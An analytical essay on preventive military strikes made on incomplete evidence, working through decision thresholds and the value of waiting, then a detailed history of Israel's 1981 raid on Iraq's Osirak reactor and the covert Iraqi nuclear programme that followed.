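# Preventive military action on incomplete evidence: Osirak, Iraq 2003, al-Kibar and the case of suspected AI projects

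## What it means to act before proof

Preventive military action is the use of force to stop a threat that may develop only later. Governments have several times taken it against weapons programmes they could not prove existed. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had bought from France. Nobody doubted that the reactor existed, but Iraq described it as a research facility and Israel believed it would serve a secret bomb programme. In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to disarm it, and afterwards found neither a large chemical and biological arsenal nor a substantial nuclear weapons programme. In September 2007 Israel bombed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. American intelligence agreed that it was a nuclear reactor, but the United States had declined to bomb it. Since 2025 some writers on strategy have proposed that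 states threaten sabotage, and in the last resort force, against a rival's bid for dominance in artificial intelligence. Anyone who acted on that proposal would face the same problem of evidence.

RAND's *Striking First* (Mueller et al., 2006), a study for the US Air Force, separates two reasons for attacking first. A state strikes pre-emptively when it believes it is about to be attacked. It strikes preventively when it expects to fight on worse terms later, often because the other side is about to gain a new weapon. The usual example of pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egypt that began the Six-Day War in 1967, and there are very few others. The study classes both Osirak and the 2003 invasion of Iraq as preventive, although the 2002 US National Security Strategy had extended the word "preemption" to cover both kinds of attack.

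The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" or under the Security Council's authority, as Franck sets out in *The Jus ad Bellum in the age of weapons of mass destruction*. Lawyers dispute how imminent an attack must be before a state may act in self-defence. The answer is still changing, particularly for weapons of mass destruction, according to *Taming the Doctrine of Pre-Emption*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook.

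### Errors, burdens and confidence

A government that acts on incomplete evidence can make two kinds of error. It can conclude that a forbidden programme exists when it does not (a false positive), as happened with Iraq in 2003, or it can miss one that does exist (a false negative). With the same evidence, a government that requires less proof before it strikes will miss fewer real programmes but bomb more innocent sites. Only better evidence can reduce both errors together. A missed bomb programme becomes obvious when the state tests a bomb, but a mistaken air strike can go unrecognised for years because the attacker has only rubble to examine. The 2003 error became clear because an army held the country and search teams could inspect the suspected sites.

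The evidentiary threshold is how probable a threat must be before a government treats action as justified, while the burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence is inconclusive. A suspect state that reveals nothing is safe if its accuser bears the burden, but its silence becomes grounds for attack if it bears the burden itself. Waxman (2009), in *Use of Force Against States that Might Have Weapons of Mass Destruction*, argued that intelligence about weapons of mass destruction is limited and will stay so, and that any rule of evidence therefore involves a policy choice about which risks to run. He expected the hardest crises to be those in which reasonable people could disagree about the intelligence and further work could not bring them to high certainty.

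Intelligence agencies express their doubts in terms of probability and confidence, which readers often confuse. Probability is how likely a thing is, and confidence is how well the agency's sources and reasoning support that judgment. An agency can have high confidence that the chance of something is about even, as with a fair coin. It can also have low confidence in a 70 per cent estimate that rests on one defector and might fall to 20 per cent next week. *Analytic Standards* (2015), the rules now in force for American agencies from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), defines "likely" as 55 to 80 per cent, "very likely" as 80 to 95, and "almost certain" as 95 to 99. Under the same rules, confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic and the analysts' grasp of the subject, and analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood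 in the same sentence.

An earlier US estimate on Iran shows why. In it the agencies assessed "with low confidence that Iran probably has imported" some weapons-usable material. Manik Suri objected in the *Harvard National Security Journal* that this pairing looks precise but gives a policymaker nothing to act on. Likelihood and confidence are still connected. The National Intelligence University illustrates this with a hypothetical invasion, where "probably" with moderate confidence is a sensible judgment but "almost certainly" with low confidence makes no sense, because poor evidence can't justify near certainty. For a government deciding whether to strike, low confidence means that new evidence could easily change the judgment, so waiting for it may have some value.

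### Existence, purpose, timing

Evidence can bear on whether a suspected facility or programme exists, what it is for, and how soon it will matter. A satellite photograph may establish that a facility exists without clarifying its purpose or timing, and a government can fool itself by assuming that confidence about one of these questions justifies confidence about another.

The purpose of a nuclear programme is hard to establish because so much of the equipment has both permitted and forbidden uses. Patrick Sullivan, director of the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, points out that every successful nuclear weapons programme has had peaceful nuclear research and production behind it. Intentions are also hard to infer from what satellites and inspectors can see. In a Lawfare post, Waxman endorsed Jeffrey Lewis's point that outsiders will struggle to determine what Iran's Supreme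 Leader has decided about building a weapon. The leader may not even have made a decision. RAND distinguishes ignorance of an adversary's plans, which better intelligence can reduce, from uncertainty about a future that is still open, which better intelligence cannot reduce. The second kind matters more in preventive cases because the threat is further away.

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium. To make plutonium, a reactor converts part of its uranium fuel, and a reprocessing plant then separates the plutonium chemically from the spent fuel. To enrich uranium, centrifuges spin uranium gas to raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 from under 1 per cent in nature to around 90 per cent. A reactor without a known reprocessing plant is therefore incomplete evidence of a weapons programme, though the plant may exist elsewhere. As a target, a reactor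 is a single large building, and bombing it becomes far more dangerous to people nearby once it has run and filled with radioactive material. Centrifuges fit into ordinary halls or tunnels, and their owner can spread them over several sites.

### Three clocks

A leader who says that time is running out may mean one of three things. The first is breakout time, the time a state would need to make enough fissile material for one bomb after deciding to do so. The second is the strike window, the period in which an attacker can still destroy the target without unacceptable harm. The third is the attacker's own timetable, which may depend on elections, a diplomatic deadline, or how long troops can stay deployed. For example, a reactor might be six weeks from start-up and five years from yielding enough plutonium for a bomb, while the army waiting to attack can stay in the field for three months.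 Saying "we have weeks" would then be accurate for the start-up date but would greatly understate the time left before the reactor could yield a bomb's worth of plutonium.

Osirak shows that the time left to attack a target can differ widely from the time left before the threat arrives. Israel argued that it had to bomb the reactor before it went critical (began sustaining a chain reaction), because a later attack could cause a meltdown. That deadline would have been the same whether Iraq was two years from a bomb or ten. RAND treats Osirak as an awkward case for its categories because the threat was long-term, as in prevention, but the opportunity to attack was closing, as in pre-emption. RAND judged that the United States faced no such closing opportunity when it invaded Iraq in 2003.

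Elaine Bunn argued in *Preemptive Action* (2003) that as an adversary gets closer to using a weapon, a strike becomes easier to justify publicly but less likely to destroy the programme, because the adversary has probably buried, dispersed or disguised what matters by then. Sullivan describes a similar problem in deciding when to strike a state approaching nuclear breakout. A government cannot safely wait for a nuclear test, since a failed strike could then bring nuclear retaliation. Waiting until the adversary is weeks or months from a working weapon would require intelligence free of uncertainty, which the government will hardly ever have. Sullivan warns that a government that keeps moving the date forward to be safe can end up justifying an attack on a peaceful energy programme.

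### How probable is probable enough

The standard way to treat risk is to multiply each option's possible losses by their probabilities and choose the option with the lower total. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* applies this method to choices between two options. Let p be the probability that the suspected programme is real, F the loss from a wrongful strike, and M the loss from leaving a real programme alone. Assume for now that a strike on a real programme succeeds and causes no loss.

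A strike then does harm only if there is no programme, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × F. Holding back does harm only if there is one, for an expected loss of p × M. Striking is the better choice when (1 − p) × F is smaller than p × M, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

With F = 40 and M = 60, in any units, the threshold is 40/100, or 0.4. If a terrorist attack or a frightening speech leads ministers to raise M to 360, the threshold drops to 40/400, or 0.1. A suspicion that was much too weak to act on is now enough, even though nobody has learned anything new about the site. In effect, the burden of proof has also moved to the suspect, who must now bring the probability below one in ten to be safe. In this sense, striking without proof need not be irrational. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014), a formal model of preventive war, also has states striking without conclusive evidence.

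Estimates of M deserve more suspicion than they usually get, because they depend on guesses about intentions. Most states that own nuclear weapons have never used them, so M should be the harm from a real programme averaged over everything its owner might do with it, including nothing, and not just the harm from a nuclear attack. F is uncertain too, and a government may choose to count it more heavily. Bunn quotes a stricter test from Condoleezza Rice, then US national security adviser, that the risks of waiting must "far outweigh" the risks of action. If "far" means three times as large, the threshold rises from the original 0.4 to 120/180, or about 0.67.

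Assuming that a successful strike does no harm also makes the case for striking look stronger than it is. A strike can kill people, provoke retaliation and lead the programme to restart underground, and Bunn notes that a strike which leaves the government in place should be judged by how long it delays the weapon. If a strike on a real programme causes harm C, the threshold becomes F / (F + M − C). With C = 20, it rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

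### What waiting is worth

So far the choice has been to strike now or never, but in most real decisions the government can also wait and find out more. In the earlier example, F = 40, M = 60 and striking a real programme carries no loss. If p = 0.5, striking now has an expected loss of 0.5 × 40 = 20, and doing nothing has an expected loss of 0.5 × 60 = 30. If those were the only choices, the government should strike.

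Suppose instead that it can wait for an inspection that is right 90 per cent of the time, whether or not there is a programme, and that it will strike only if the inspection finds one. The strike window might close before the result arrives, but only if the programme is real, in which case the probability is r.

| What happens | Chance | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real programme; the window closes first | 0.5 × r | 60 | 30r |
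| Real programme; window open; inspectors miss it | 0.5 × (1 − r) × 0.1 | 60 | 3 − 3r |
| Real programme; window open; inspectors find it; strike | 0.5 × (1 − r) × 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| No programme; inspectors wrongly report one; strike | 0.5 × 0.1 | 40 | 2 |
| No programme; inspectors clear the site | 0.5 × 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 5 + 27r. If the window is certain to stay open, waiting has an expected loss of 5, a quarter of the loss from striking at once. Waiting stays the better choice until 5 + 27r reaches 20, which happens when r is 15/27, or about 0.56. With these numbers, then, the window has to be more likely than not to close before a government should give up the inspection. (An innocent reactor can also start up and become too dangerous to bomb. If the window closes on innocent sites at the same rate, some mistaken strikes never happen, the total becomes 5 + 25r, and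 the break-even point rises to 0.6.)

Fear distorts this decision even more than it distorted the simple threshold. With M back up at 360, striking now still has an expected loss of 20, but waiting has an expected loss of 20 + 162r, so any chance that the window will close makes an immediate strike look better. This is because a clean report from a 90 per cent reliable inspector still leaves a one-in-ten chance of a hidden programme, which is exactly the threshold for striking. A clean report can therefore no longer give the government a reason to hold back, even though the inspectors are as reliable as before.

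Real inspections also answer less of the question than the one in the example. Inspectors who are right nine times in ten about whether a reactor exists may be little better than chance at judging what its owner intends to do with it, and no inspection can reveal a decision the owner has not yet made.

Two advisers can agree about the weapons programme and everything else in the example but disagree about r, the chance that the window closes. One puts r at 0.3, which gives waiting an expected loss of 13.1, and advises patience. The other puts it at 0.8, which gives a loss of 26.6, and advises an attack this week. They differ over a start-up date, or over how quickly the other side can move equipment into a tunnel, and they estimate these from the same satellites, informants and guesswork as everything else in the file. A minister who wants a strike can therefore strengthen the case for one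 by shortening the estimate of the window, without changing the evidence of a weapons programme.

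## Israel's decision to bomb Osirak, 1981

Iraq first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor that would have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, according to the political scientist Reiter in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. France declined, but agreed in 1975 to supply a 70-megawatt research reactor of its Osiris type, which Israel later bombed, and a much smaller one called Isis. (The name Osirak combines "Osiris" and "Iraq"; the Iraqis called the reactors Tammuz.) Engineers use Osiris reactors, whose cores sit in open pools of ordinary water, to test how materials withstand radiation.

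The contract specified fuel enriched to 93 per cent, which can also be used in a bomb. In the late 1970s France tried to substitute a new fuel, Caramel, enriched to about 7 per cent, which would run the reactor but could not form the core of a weapon. Iraq refused, and France gave way, partly because Caramel was not yet on the market. In June 1980 France delivered about 12 kilograms of the highly enriched fuel. Iraq accepted a good deal of supervision. Bennett Ramberg, a former US State Department official, lists the terms in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*: regular inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), seals on the fuel, automatic cameras around the core, and French management of the reactor until 1989. France also promised to withhold new fuel if it found evidence of misuse.

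### How Osirak could have supplied a bomb

Iraq could have tried to steal the fuel itself. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as a "significant quantity", meaning enough for one bomb, and Iraq had about half that. Gruemm, the head of the agency's safeguards department, explained in *Safeguards and Tamuz* that his inspectors therefore planned only two or three visits a year at first, and one every two weeks once Iraq held more than 25 kilograms of fresh fuel.

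The alternative was to make plutonium. Iraq already owned natural and depleted uranium, which its technicians would have had to shape into "fertile" elements, meaning ones whose uranium-238 turns into plutonium when it absorbs neutrons. They would then have removed the reflector elements from the reactor, spread 15 to 20 fertile elements among the fuel, and packed a blanket of more around the core. After irradiation, they would have moved the elements to a hot cell, a shielded room where operators handle radioactive material by remote control, and separated the plutonium chemically. Italy was supplying Iraq with a laboratory that had hot cells.

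Hiding all this would have been difficult. An inspector looking down through the pool's clear water could have seen whether someone had rearranged the core. Gruemm added that the blanket might need conspicuous extra cooling equipment, and that the reactor would burn several full cores of fuel a year, all of which had to come from France. Reiter estimates that a single weapon would have required some 1,200 movements of radioactive rods, each weighing up to 20 kilograms, in and out of a pool where French technicians worked every day. The Iraqis would also have had to falsify the operating records.

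Estimates of how much plutonium Osirak could have made differ enormously, mainly because they make different assumptions about how much Iraq could have produced without being caught. Most of the figures below come from Reiter's survey. The last column is the IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium, 8 kilograms, divided by the yearly output, except where the original estimate was given as a length of time.

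| Estimate | Plutonium per year | What it assumes | Time to one bomb's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congressional Research Service, 1981 | not given | Iraq evades all inspections; most likely conditions | 10–30 years |
| CIA, 1983 | 1 kg | No blanket around the core | 8 years |
| IAEA official, 1983 | not given | Iraq evades inspections | 4 years |
| Iraq's own estimate, 1979 | 2 kg | Not stated | 4 years |
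| France | 4 kg | Not stated | 2 years |
| Israel | 8 kg | Not stated | 1 year |
| CIA, 1983 | 10 kg | A blanket around the core | about 10 months |
| Gruemm, 1981 | 8–16 kg | Best possible arrangement; several cores of fuel a year | 6–12 months |

The CIA's higher figure is ten times its lower one only because it includes the blanket, which the CIA strongly believed Iraq would struggle to build without the IAEA or the French noticing. Israel's figure is close to the higher one, so Israel probably assumed that Iraq had already converted the reactor to weapons work. Reiter also notes that an attachment to the reactor would have limited it to 40 megawatts instead of 70, and that faulty aluminium pipes would eventually have needed repairs costing about $25 million.

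### What Israel knew and what it inferred

The reactor stood under a 60-foot dome. The CIA's director, William Casey, gave Israel almost unrestricted access to American satellite pictures of the site, according to the Air & Space Forces Association's *Air Strike at Osirak* (2012).

Israel inferred the reactor's purpose from Saddam Hussein's statements and Iraq's nuclear procurement. In September 1975 Saddam, then vice-president, publicly called the French deal "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Iraq had asked for a reactor better suited to producing plutonium before it settled for Osiris, had turned down the Caramel fuel, and had acquired hot cells and a stock of natural uranium. Israelis also argued that a country with so much oil did not need nuclear power, though this was a weak argument against a research reactor, which generates no electricity. Each of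 Iraq's procurement choices could have had a civilian explanation, but together they suggested that Iraq at least wanted the option of a bomb. The United States suspected the same. In July 1979 its diplomats told Italy of an "American strong belief" that Iraq was pursuing a nuclear capability, according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*.

The Israelis were right about what Saddam wanted. Iraqi records that American forces captured after 2003 show that between 1978 and 1981 he repeatedly told aides that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. But his nuclear programme was in poor shape. He had jailed two of its senior scientists, and a Norwegian scholar who later interviewed people from the programme called it "both directionless and disorganized". Osirak was unlikely to give him the plutonium he wanted, but the Israelis treated good evidence of his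 intentions as evidence of what the reactor could do. Ramberg thinks that both Saddam and the Israelis overestimated it.

According to Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981*, France had taken secret measures to prevent an Iraqi weapons programme, but it is unclear whether anyone told the Israelis.

### From sabotage to an air strike

Israel first asked France and Italy to stop their exports, lobbied the United States for support, and leaked alarming accounts of the reactor to the press. On 6 April 1979 explosions in a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French Mediterranean coast, damaged the reactor cores just before shipment, delaying the project by about six months. Bombers then attacked the offices of Italian and French suppliers, and assassins killed an Egyptian and two Iraqis who worked for the programme, but the deliveries continued. Reiter attributes the warehouse explosions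 to Israeli agents, but says only that they may have been behind the killings.

Iran attacked the site next, in late September 1980, when the Iran–Iraq war had just begun. Two F-4s struck the complex with rockets and guns but did little damage. The CIA reported the raid in its daily summary of 1 October, which Unredacted's *Document Friday When Iran Bombed Iraq's Nuclear Reactor* (2012) reproduces, along with the suggestion that Iran probably passed its reconnaissance photographs to Israel. The raid also made the site harder to monitor. Iraq kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months. When they returned in January 1981, they had to work at night under a wartime blackout, partly by flashlight, but they accounted for all the fuel.

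By then Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, had already decided to use force. He raised the matter with his security cabinet on 14 October 1980, where Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin, the military intelligence chief Yehoshua Saguy and others doubted that Iraq could build a bomb, that an air strike would work, and that Israel could bear the political consequences. Begin told them there would be "no other Holocaust in this century". Ariel Sharon, Foreign Minister Yitzhak Shamir and the chief of staff, Rafael Eitan, supported him, and that month the cabinet approved a strike by ten votes to six.

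After the vote, Ezer Weizman, who had opposed an attack as defence minister before resigning, learned of the decision and lobbied ministers to prevent the raid, according to JTA's *Behind the Headlines the Unofficial Information Network*. Saguy and Yitzhak Hofi, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, also pressed Begin to call it off. In December the American ambassador, Samuel Lewis, assured Begin that Washington was pressing France and Italy to reconsider their nuclear cooperation with Iraq, and warned him that "precipitate action" would badly set back the prospects for peace.

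Begin set the raid for 17 May 1981. Shimon Peres, leader of the opposition Labor Party, heard of it and urged him to wait, because François Mitterrand, who became president of France that month, had assured Peres that he would remove the reactor's military potential. Begin postponed the attack. Mitterrand then concluded that the existing contract bound him. Begin was furious and rescheduled the raid for Sunday 7 June.

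Kroeger (1981) reported for the UPI news agency, in *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981*, that most of Prime Minister Menachem Begin's ministers learned the raid was happening when he summoned them to his house at five that afternoon. Eight F-16s dropped 16 bombs in 80 seconds, and 14 of them hit the reactor.

### The July deadline

In the autumn of 1980, Israeli military intelligence estimated that the reactor would start up between July and November 1981. The Government of Israel's *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981), written after the raid, gives two possible dates, the beginning of July or the beginning of September. Begin's government argued that bombing the reactor once it was "hot" would spread lethal fallout over Baghdad and harm tens of thousands of people, so no Israeli government could consider it.

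By every estimate, Iraq would have needed more time to build a bomb after the reactor started. If the reactor had started on 1 July 1981 and Iraq had immediately begun making plutonium undetected, it would have had enough for a bomb by mid-1982, based on Israel's figure of 8 kilograms a year. The CIA's lower figure moves that date to 1989, and the Congressional Research Service's to between 1991 and 2011. Iraq would then still have had to separate the plutonium and build a working weapon, and Reiter notes that Iraqi scientists had not solved the main design problems even ten years later.

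People at the time were already confusing the two kinds of deadline. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Wars & Operations* reports that some estimates in 1981 put Iraq five to ten years from a bomb and others only one or two. The Jerusalem Post's *First Word When Armageddon Loomed*, a recollection from inside Begin's office, says the Mossad believed Osirak was "on the brink of producing a bomb". That can't have been true, because the reactor had never run and so had made no plutonium. It is also hard to reconcile with Hofi's efforts to stop the raid.

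Even the deadline for a strike was less definite than Begin suggested. The danger to Baghdad from bombing the reactor would have grown over its first weeks of operation. Richard Wilson, an American physicist who inspected the wreckage in December 1982, disputed that bombing a working Osirak would have spread fallout over the city at all. France would also still have controlled the fuel after start-up, so Israel would not have been helpless if it had not bombed in June.

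An election was also due at the end of June, and Peres was ahead in the polls. Begin expected to lose and did not trust Peres to order the attack, so he wanted to destroy the reactor while he was still in office. Time's *Attack* reported that Peres accused the government of bending "national affairs to suit party aims". Peter Ford largely sided with the critics in his 2004 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, excerpted in the History News Network's *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*. He wrote that every intelligence indicator showed Begin that Israel had time to deal with the reactor by other means, and that ideology and domestic politics explained the early June date.

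Ford is right about the bomb but overstates the case about the time left to strike. If the July estimate was correct, Begin had 24 days left on 7 June, too few for another round of diplomacy with a French government that had just said it would honour the contract. If the September or November estimate was correct, he had three to five months, and whoever won the election could have made the decision. Begin acted on the earliest date. That was cautious if he feared only missing the chance to strike, but it also happened to let him make the decision instead of Peres.

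### Begin's claims and the answers to them

The Government of Israel announced that it knew from sources "whose reliability is beyond any doubt" that Iraq had designed the reactor to make atomic bombs for use against Israel. As proof that Israel was the target, it cited Saddam's supposed statement, after the Iranian raid, that the reactor was meant for Israel alone. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, examined this evidence in a letter from 10 Downing Street (1981) to two correspondents who had defended the attack. She told them that Saddam did not appear to have made any such statement, and that Israel now acknowledged that the quotation they had sent her from the Iraqi newspaper *Al-Jumhuriyah* did not exist. The paper had run an editorial that called the reactor a grave danger to Israel, but the editorial was describing what Begin and other Israelis said.

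Thatcher also wrote that Saddam had always called the programme peaceful, which is hard to reconcile with his 1975 statement. Israel chose to publicise a doubtful quotation although it had a real one that supported its case. The doubtful one still appeared in the Air & Space Forces Association's account, in which Saddam sent word after Iran's raid that his nuclear effort was aimed at "the Zionist foe".

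A few days after the attack, Begin announced that the bombs had also destroyed a secret installation 40 metres under the reactor, where the Iraqis had intended to make their weapons out of the inspectors' sight. The next day he changed the depth to 4 metres. The IAEA and the French designers both denied that any secret room existed. Gruemm thought Begin must mean the vault that held the motors for the control rods. A thick concrete slab and a heavy steel plate shielded the vault so that maintenance workers could enter safely, and they would also have kept out the neutrons needed to make plutonium. According to *Time*, Begin had probably mistaken a different underground room for a bomb factory. This room was an experimental channel that a beam of neutrons could enter. Iraq could have made some plutonium there, but far less than in the core, and Gruemm's inspectors planned to assess the room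 before the reactor started.

Israel was also wrong about the foreign workers. It chose a Sunday because it expected the French and Italian technicians to be away, but their day off was Friday. Afterwards it announced that the timing had worked and that no foreigner was hurt. Most of the technicians had gone home by the time of the attack, but the bombing killed one Frenchman. Reports of Iraqi deaths ranged from none to ten.

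### Was it a reasonable hedge?

The best defence of the raid is that every safeguard on the reactor relied on someone continuing to cooperate. This argument holds even if there was no secret chamber and Osirak was a poor source of plutonium. France could cut off the fuel, but it wanted Iraqi oil and had already given in over Caramel. The French managers would leave in 1989. Iraq could shut the inspectors out, as it had done for months in 1980, or leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty at three months' notice. The Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman accepted that safeguards worked as long as a state respected them, but objected that a state could stop respecting them at any time. Gruemm, who thought the raid unjustified, took this objection seriously. He wrote that detecting cheating would deter nobody unless the Security Council was prepared to punish it. Iraq's failed attempt to turn its safeguarded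 French fuel into a weapon before the 1991 Gulf War lends the argument some support.

This defence has a gap in the case of Osirak, though. If Iraq had expelled the French and the inspectors, the world would have known, and the fuel would have stopped. Imad Khadduri, an Iraqi nuclear scientist, wrote that the small amount of fresh fuel Iraq was allowed would have defeated any such attempt from the start. Cheating in secret was not much more promising. Reiter lists IAEA and French officials, American physicists and a US arms control official who concluded that inspection would probably have worked. The main dissenter among the Iraqi scientists, Khidhir Hamza, kept changing his account. In 1998 he and the physicist David Albright wrote that the Iraqis had believed they could get past the cameras, but in 2003 he conceded that "it was difficult to cheat using that reactor".

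The raid also missed the only bomb-grade material in Iraq. When inspectors returned in November 1981, they found all the French fuel, about 12.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, most of it in the pool of the small, undamaged reactor next door. The attack was a poor hedge in hindsight because it pushed Saddam towards a larger and secret weapons programme.

Israel had good grounds for thinking that Saddam wanted a bomb but weak grounds for thinking that this reactor would soon give him one. Begin could still justify the raid to himself because he feared that being wrong about Iraq might mean a second Holocaust. With a loss that large as M in the earlier formula, no assurance from French managers or IAEA inspectors could have stopped him.

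### Resolution 487 and the Begin doctrine

On 19 June 1981 all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, voted for *Resolution 487 (1981)*. The Council strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and a serious threat to the whole IAEA safeguards system. It told Israel to refrain from such attacks, declared that Iraq was entitled to redress, and urged Israel, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection. It also noted the IAEA's testimony that safeguards in Iraq had worked satisfactorily "to date". The testimony was correct but did not address Israel's complaint, which was about what Iraq would do once the reactor was running.

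The Council imposed no sanctions, and the American response was similarly mild. Secretary of State Alexander Haig proposed to condemn Israel harshly but "draw the line on punishment", and Washington held back some F-16s until September. Acting Secretary of State Walter Stoessel told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in June 1981 that the United States had its own "serious misgivings" about where Iraq's nuclear programme was heading (*The Israeli Air Strike*, 1981). He objected that Israel had not exhausted diplomacy.

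Israel did not accept the Council's instruction to refrain from such attacks. Its announcement of the raid had ended with a promise: "Under no circumstances will we allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction" against Israelis. This became known as the Begin doctrine, and Israel acted on it again when it bombed Syria's reactor in 2007. The promise does not specify how sure Israel must be that a facility is for weapons, or how close the weapons must be to completion. Begin also argued that Israel could not bomb a running reactor because of the fallout. If that is right, and Israel must not let an enemy's reactor make plutonium for bombs, it has to attack before start-up, when inspectors have not yet had a chance to see how the owner will use the reactor.

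## Iraq's hidden programme and the suspect sites of 1998

When Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor, Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, had been in detention since 1979. In September 1981 Saddam Hussein brought him back to work on the nuclear programme, which he later ran. By Reiter's account, Saddam told him that Iraq could not hold off the Israelis without a deterrent, and that the goal was now to build one in secret. Jafar persuaded Saddam to keep Iraq in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so that inspectors could go on confirming that Osirak was a ruin. "Better we stay inside and learn how to deceive them," he argued. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught the Iraqis to scatter and disguise their plants, to hide the plants' heat from satellites, and to fit walls that would blow away under a bomb and leave the frame standing.

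France declined to rebuild Osirak. In 1985 Iraq started Project 182, a plan for a secret plutonium reactor, but abandoned it in 1988 without getting past theoretical studies. Iraq put most of its effort into enriching uranium. One method used centrifuges, with technology from West Germany. The other was electromagnetic separation, in which a magnetic field bends a beam of charged uranium atoms. The lighter uranium-235 curves more sharply and lands in a separate collector.

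Reiter reports that the programme had 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid, and 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. These figures come partly from Khidhir Hamza, the scientist who kept changing his account of whether Iraq could have cheated at Osirak. David Albright, who once wrote an article with him, later concluded that Hamza had begun to exaggerate his experiences. But even if Hamza inflated the increase several times over, the programme still grew a great deal.

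### Did the strike buy time?

Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, said in 2002 that the raid had delayed Iraq by as much as 15 years. Kenneth Pollack, who had served on the US National Security Council, thought only that it had delayed Iraq just long enough for the 1991 Gulf War, and the sanctions and inspections that followed, to stop it for good. Reiter considers Jeremy Tamsett's 2004 article the best-argued defence of the raid. Tamsett argued that Iraq had no bomb by 1991 because losing the reactor had forced it to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment. In his account, enrichment brought supply, scientific and engineering problems that Iraq never overcame, and used up money that it might have spent on secret reactors.

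Reiter gives three reasons for doubting that the raid succeeded. Osirak was a poor source of plutonium, cheating there would probably have led France to cut off the fuel, and the attack may have strengthened Saddam's commitment to getting a bomb. He objects that Tamsett assumes an output of 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, about three times Israel's own estimate. He also thinks Tamsett underrates the enrichment programme. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, equipment to make more, and plans for a thousand. Jafar expected the thousand to be ready by 1993 or 1994, when Iraq would have had enough material for one bomb. Albright estimated that it would have had enough for two bombs in total by 1995.

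Reiter adds that Iraq would probably have had no bomb in 1991 even if Israel had not bombed Osirak, because its scientists had not mastered the explosive lenses that compress the core or the device that starts the chain reaction. If he is right, the absence of a bomb in 1991 is not evidence that the raid worked or that it failed.

In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used Iraqi sources to write a new history of the programme. She concluded that the attack triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Despite gross inefficiency, Iraq "stood on the threshold" of a nuclear capability a decade later. In an earlier article, quoted by Media Matters, she wrote that Iraq had no organisation, staff or funding dedicated to acquiring nuclear weapons before June 1981, but had all three three months after the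 strike.

The Duelfer Report, the final report of the American search for Iraq's weapons after 2003, gave a similar account. It said that by the mid-1980s the loss of the reactor and Iraq's failure to replace it had "compelled the Iraqis to pursue a more clandestine uranium enrichment program". Lewis (2005) quotes this passage in *Osirak Revisited* and argues that anyone who thinks the raid slowed Iraq down has to judge, on technical grounds, whether a plutonium reactor under inspection was more dangerous than a secret enrichment programme; he would rather have faced the reactor.

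Much of the evidence comes from scientists with reputations to protect. Imad Khadduri said he had been certain that the work before 1981 was peaceful. In a statement published in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program*, he recalled that after the bombing "we were so angry that we were ready to work on a military program". That account clears him of working on a bomb before Israel attacked. Hamza had reason to tell a different story, because he promoted himself in America as Saddam's bomb-maker. He wrote that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon. Lewis calls the Iraqi scientists "unanimous" that Osirak was not part of a secret weapons programme, but Hamza's memoir makes that unanimity hard to accept.

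Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Saddam would have done if Israel had left the reactor alone, and better witnesses would not settle that. He had wanted a bomb since at least 1975. Reiter accepts that effective inspections at Osirak might eventually have driven him to work in secret anyway, and argues only that the raid probably made this happen sooner. Nobody can say how many years sooner. France might have supplied only low-enriched fuel from then on, or it might have given way again. The war with Iran was also consuming Iraq's money and industry, and The National Interest's *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear* calls it "impossible to know" whether Iraq would have gone faster with the reactor. But the claim that Israel gained a decade or more holds only if Osirak could have made plutonium for bombs without the French noticing,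 and the evidence for that was weak even in 1981.

### What inspectors found in 1991

After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Iraq at first denied having a nuclear weapons programme. In June 1991 inspectors went to a military site near Falluja and photographed lorries leaving with huge magnets used to enrich uranium by electromagnetic separation, while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment work in July. In September another team found papers on bomb design in a Baghdad office building. When the inspectors refused to hand them back, Iraqi troops kept them surrounded in a car park for four days.

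Intelligence had missed most of this. The US Air Force's history, the *Gulf War Air Power Survey*, records that planners started the bombing campaign with two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors later uncovered more than twenty. In a declassified study of Iraq's nuclear intentions, included in Burr and Richelson's *Proliferation Watch*, CIA analysts had seen "no hard evidence" that Iraq was intent on a weapons capability, though they thought a bomb would suit its regional ambitions. The IAEA had inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material throughout the 1980s, much as Jafar had planned.

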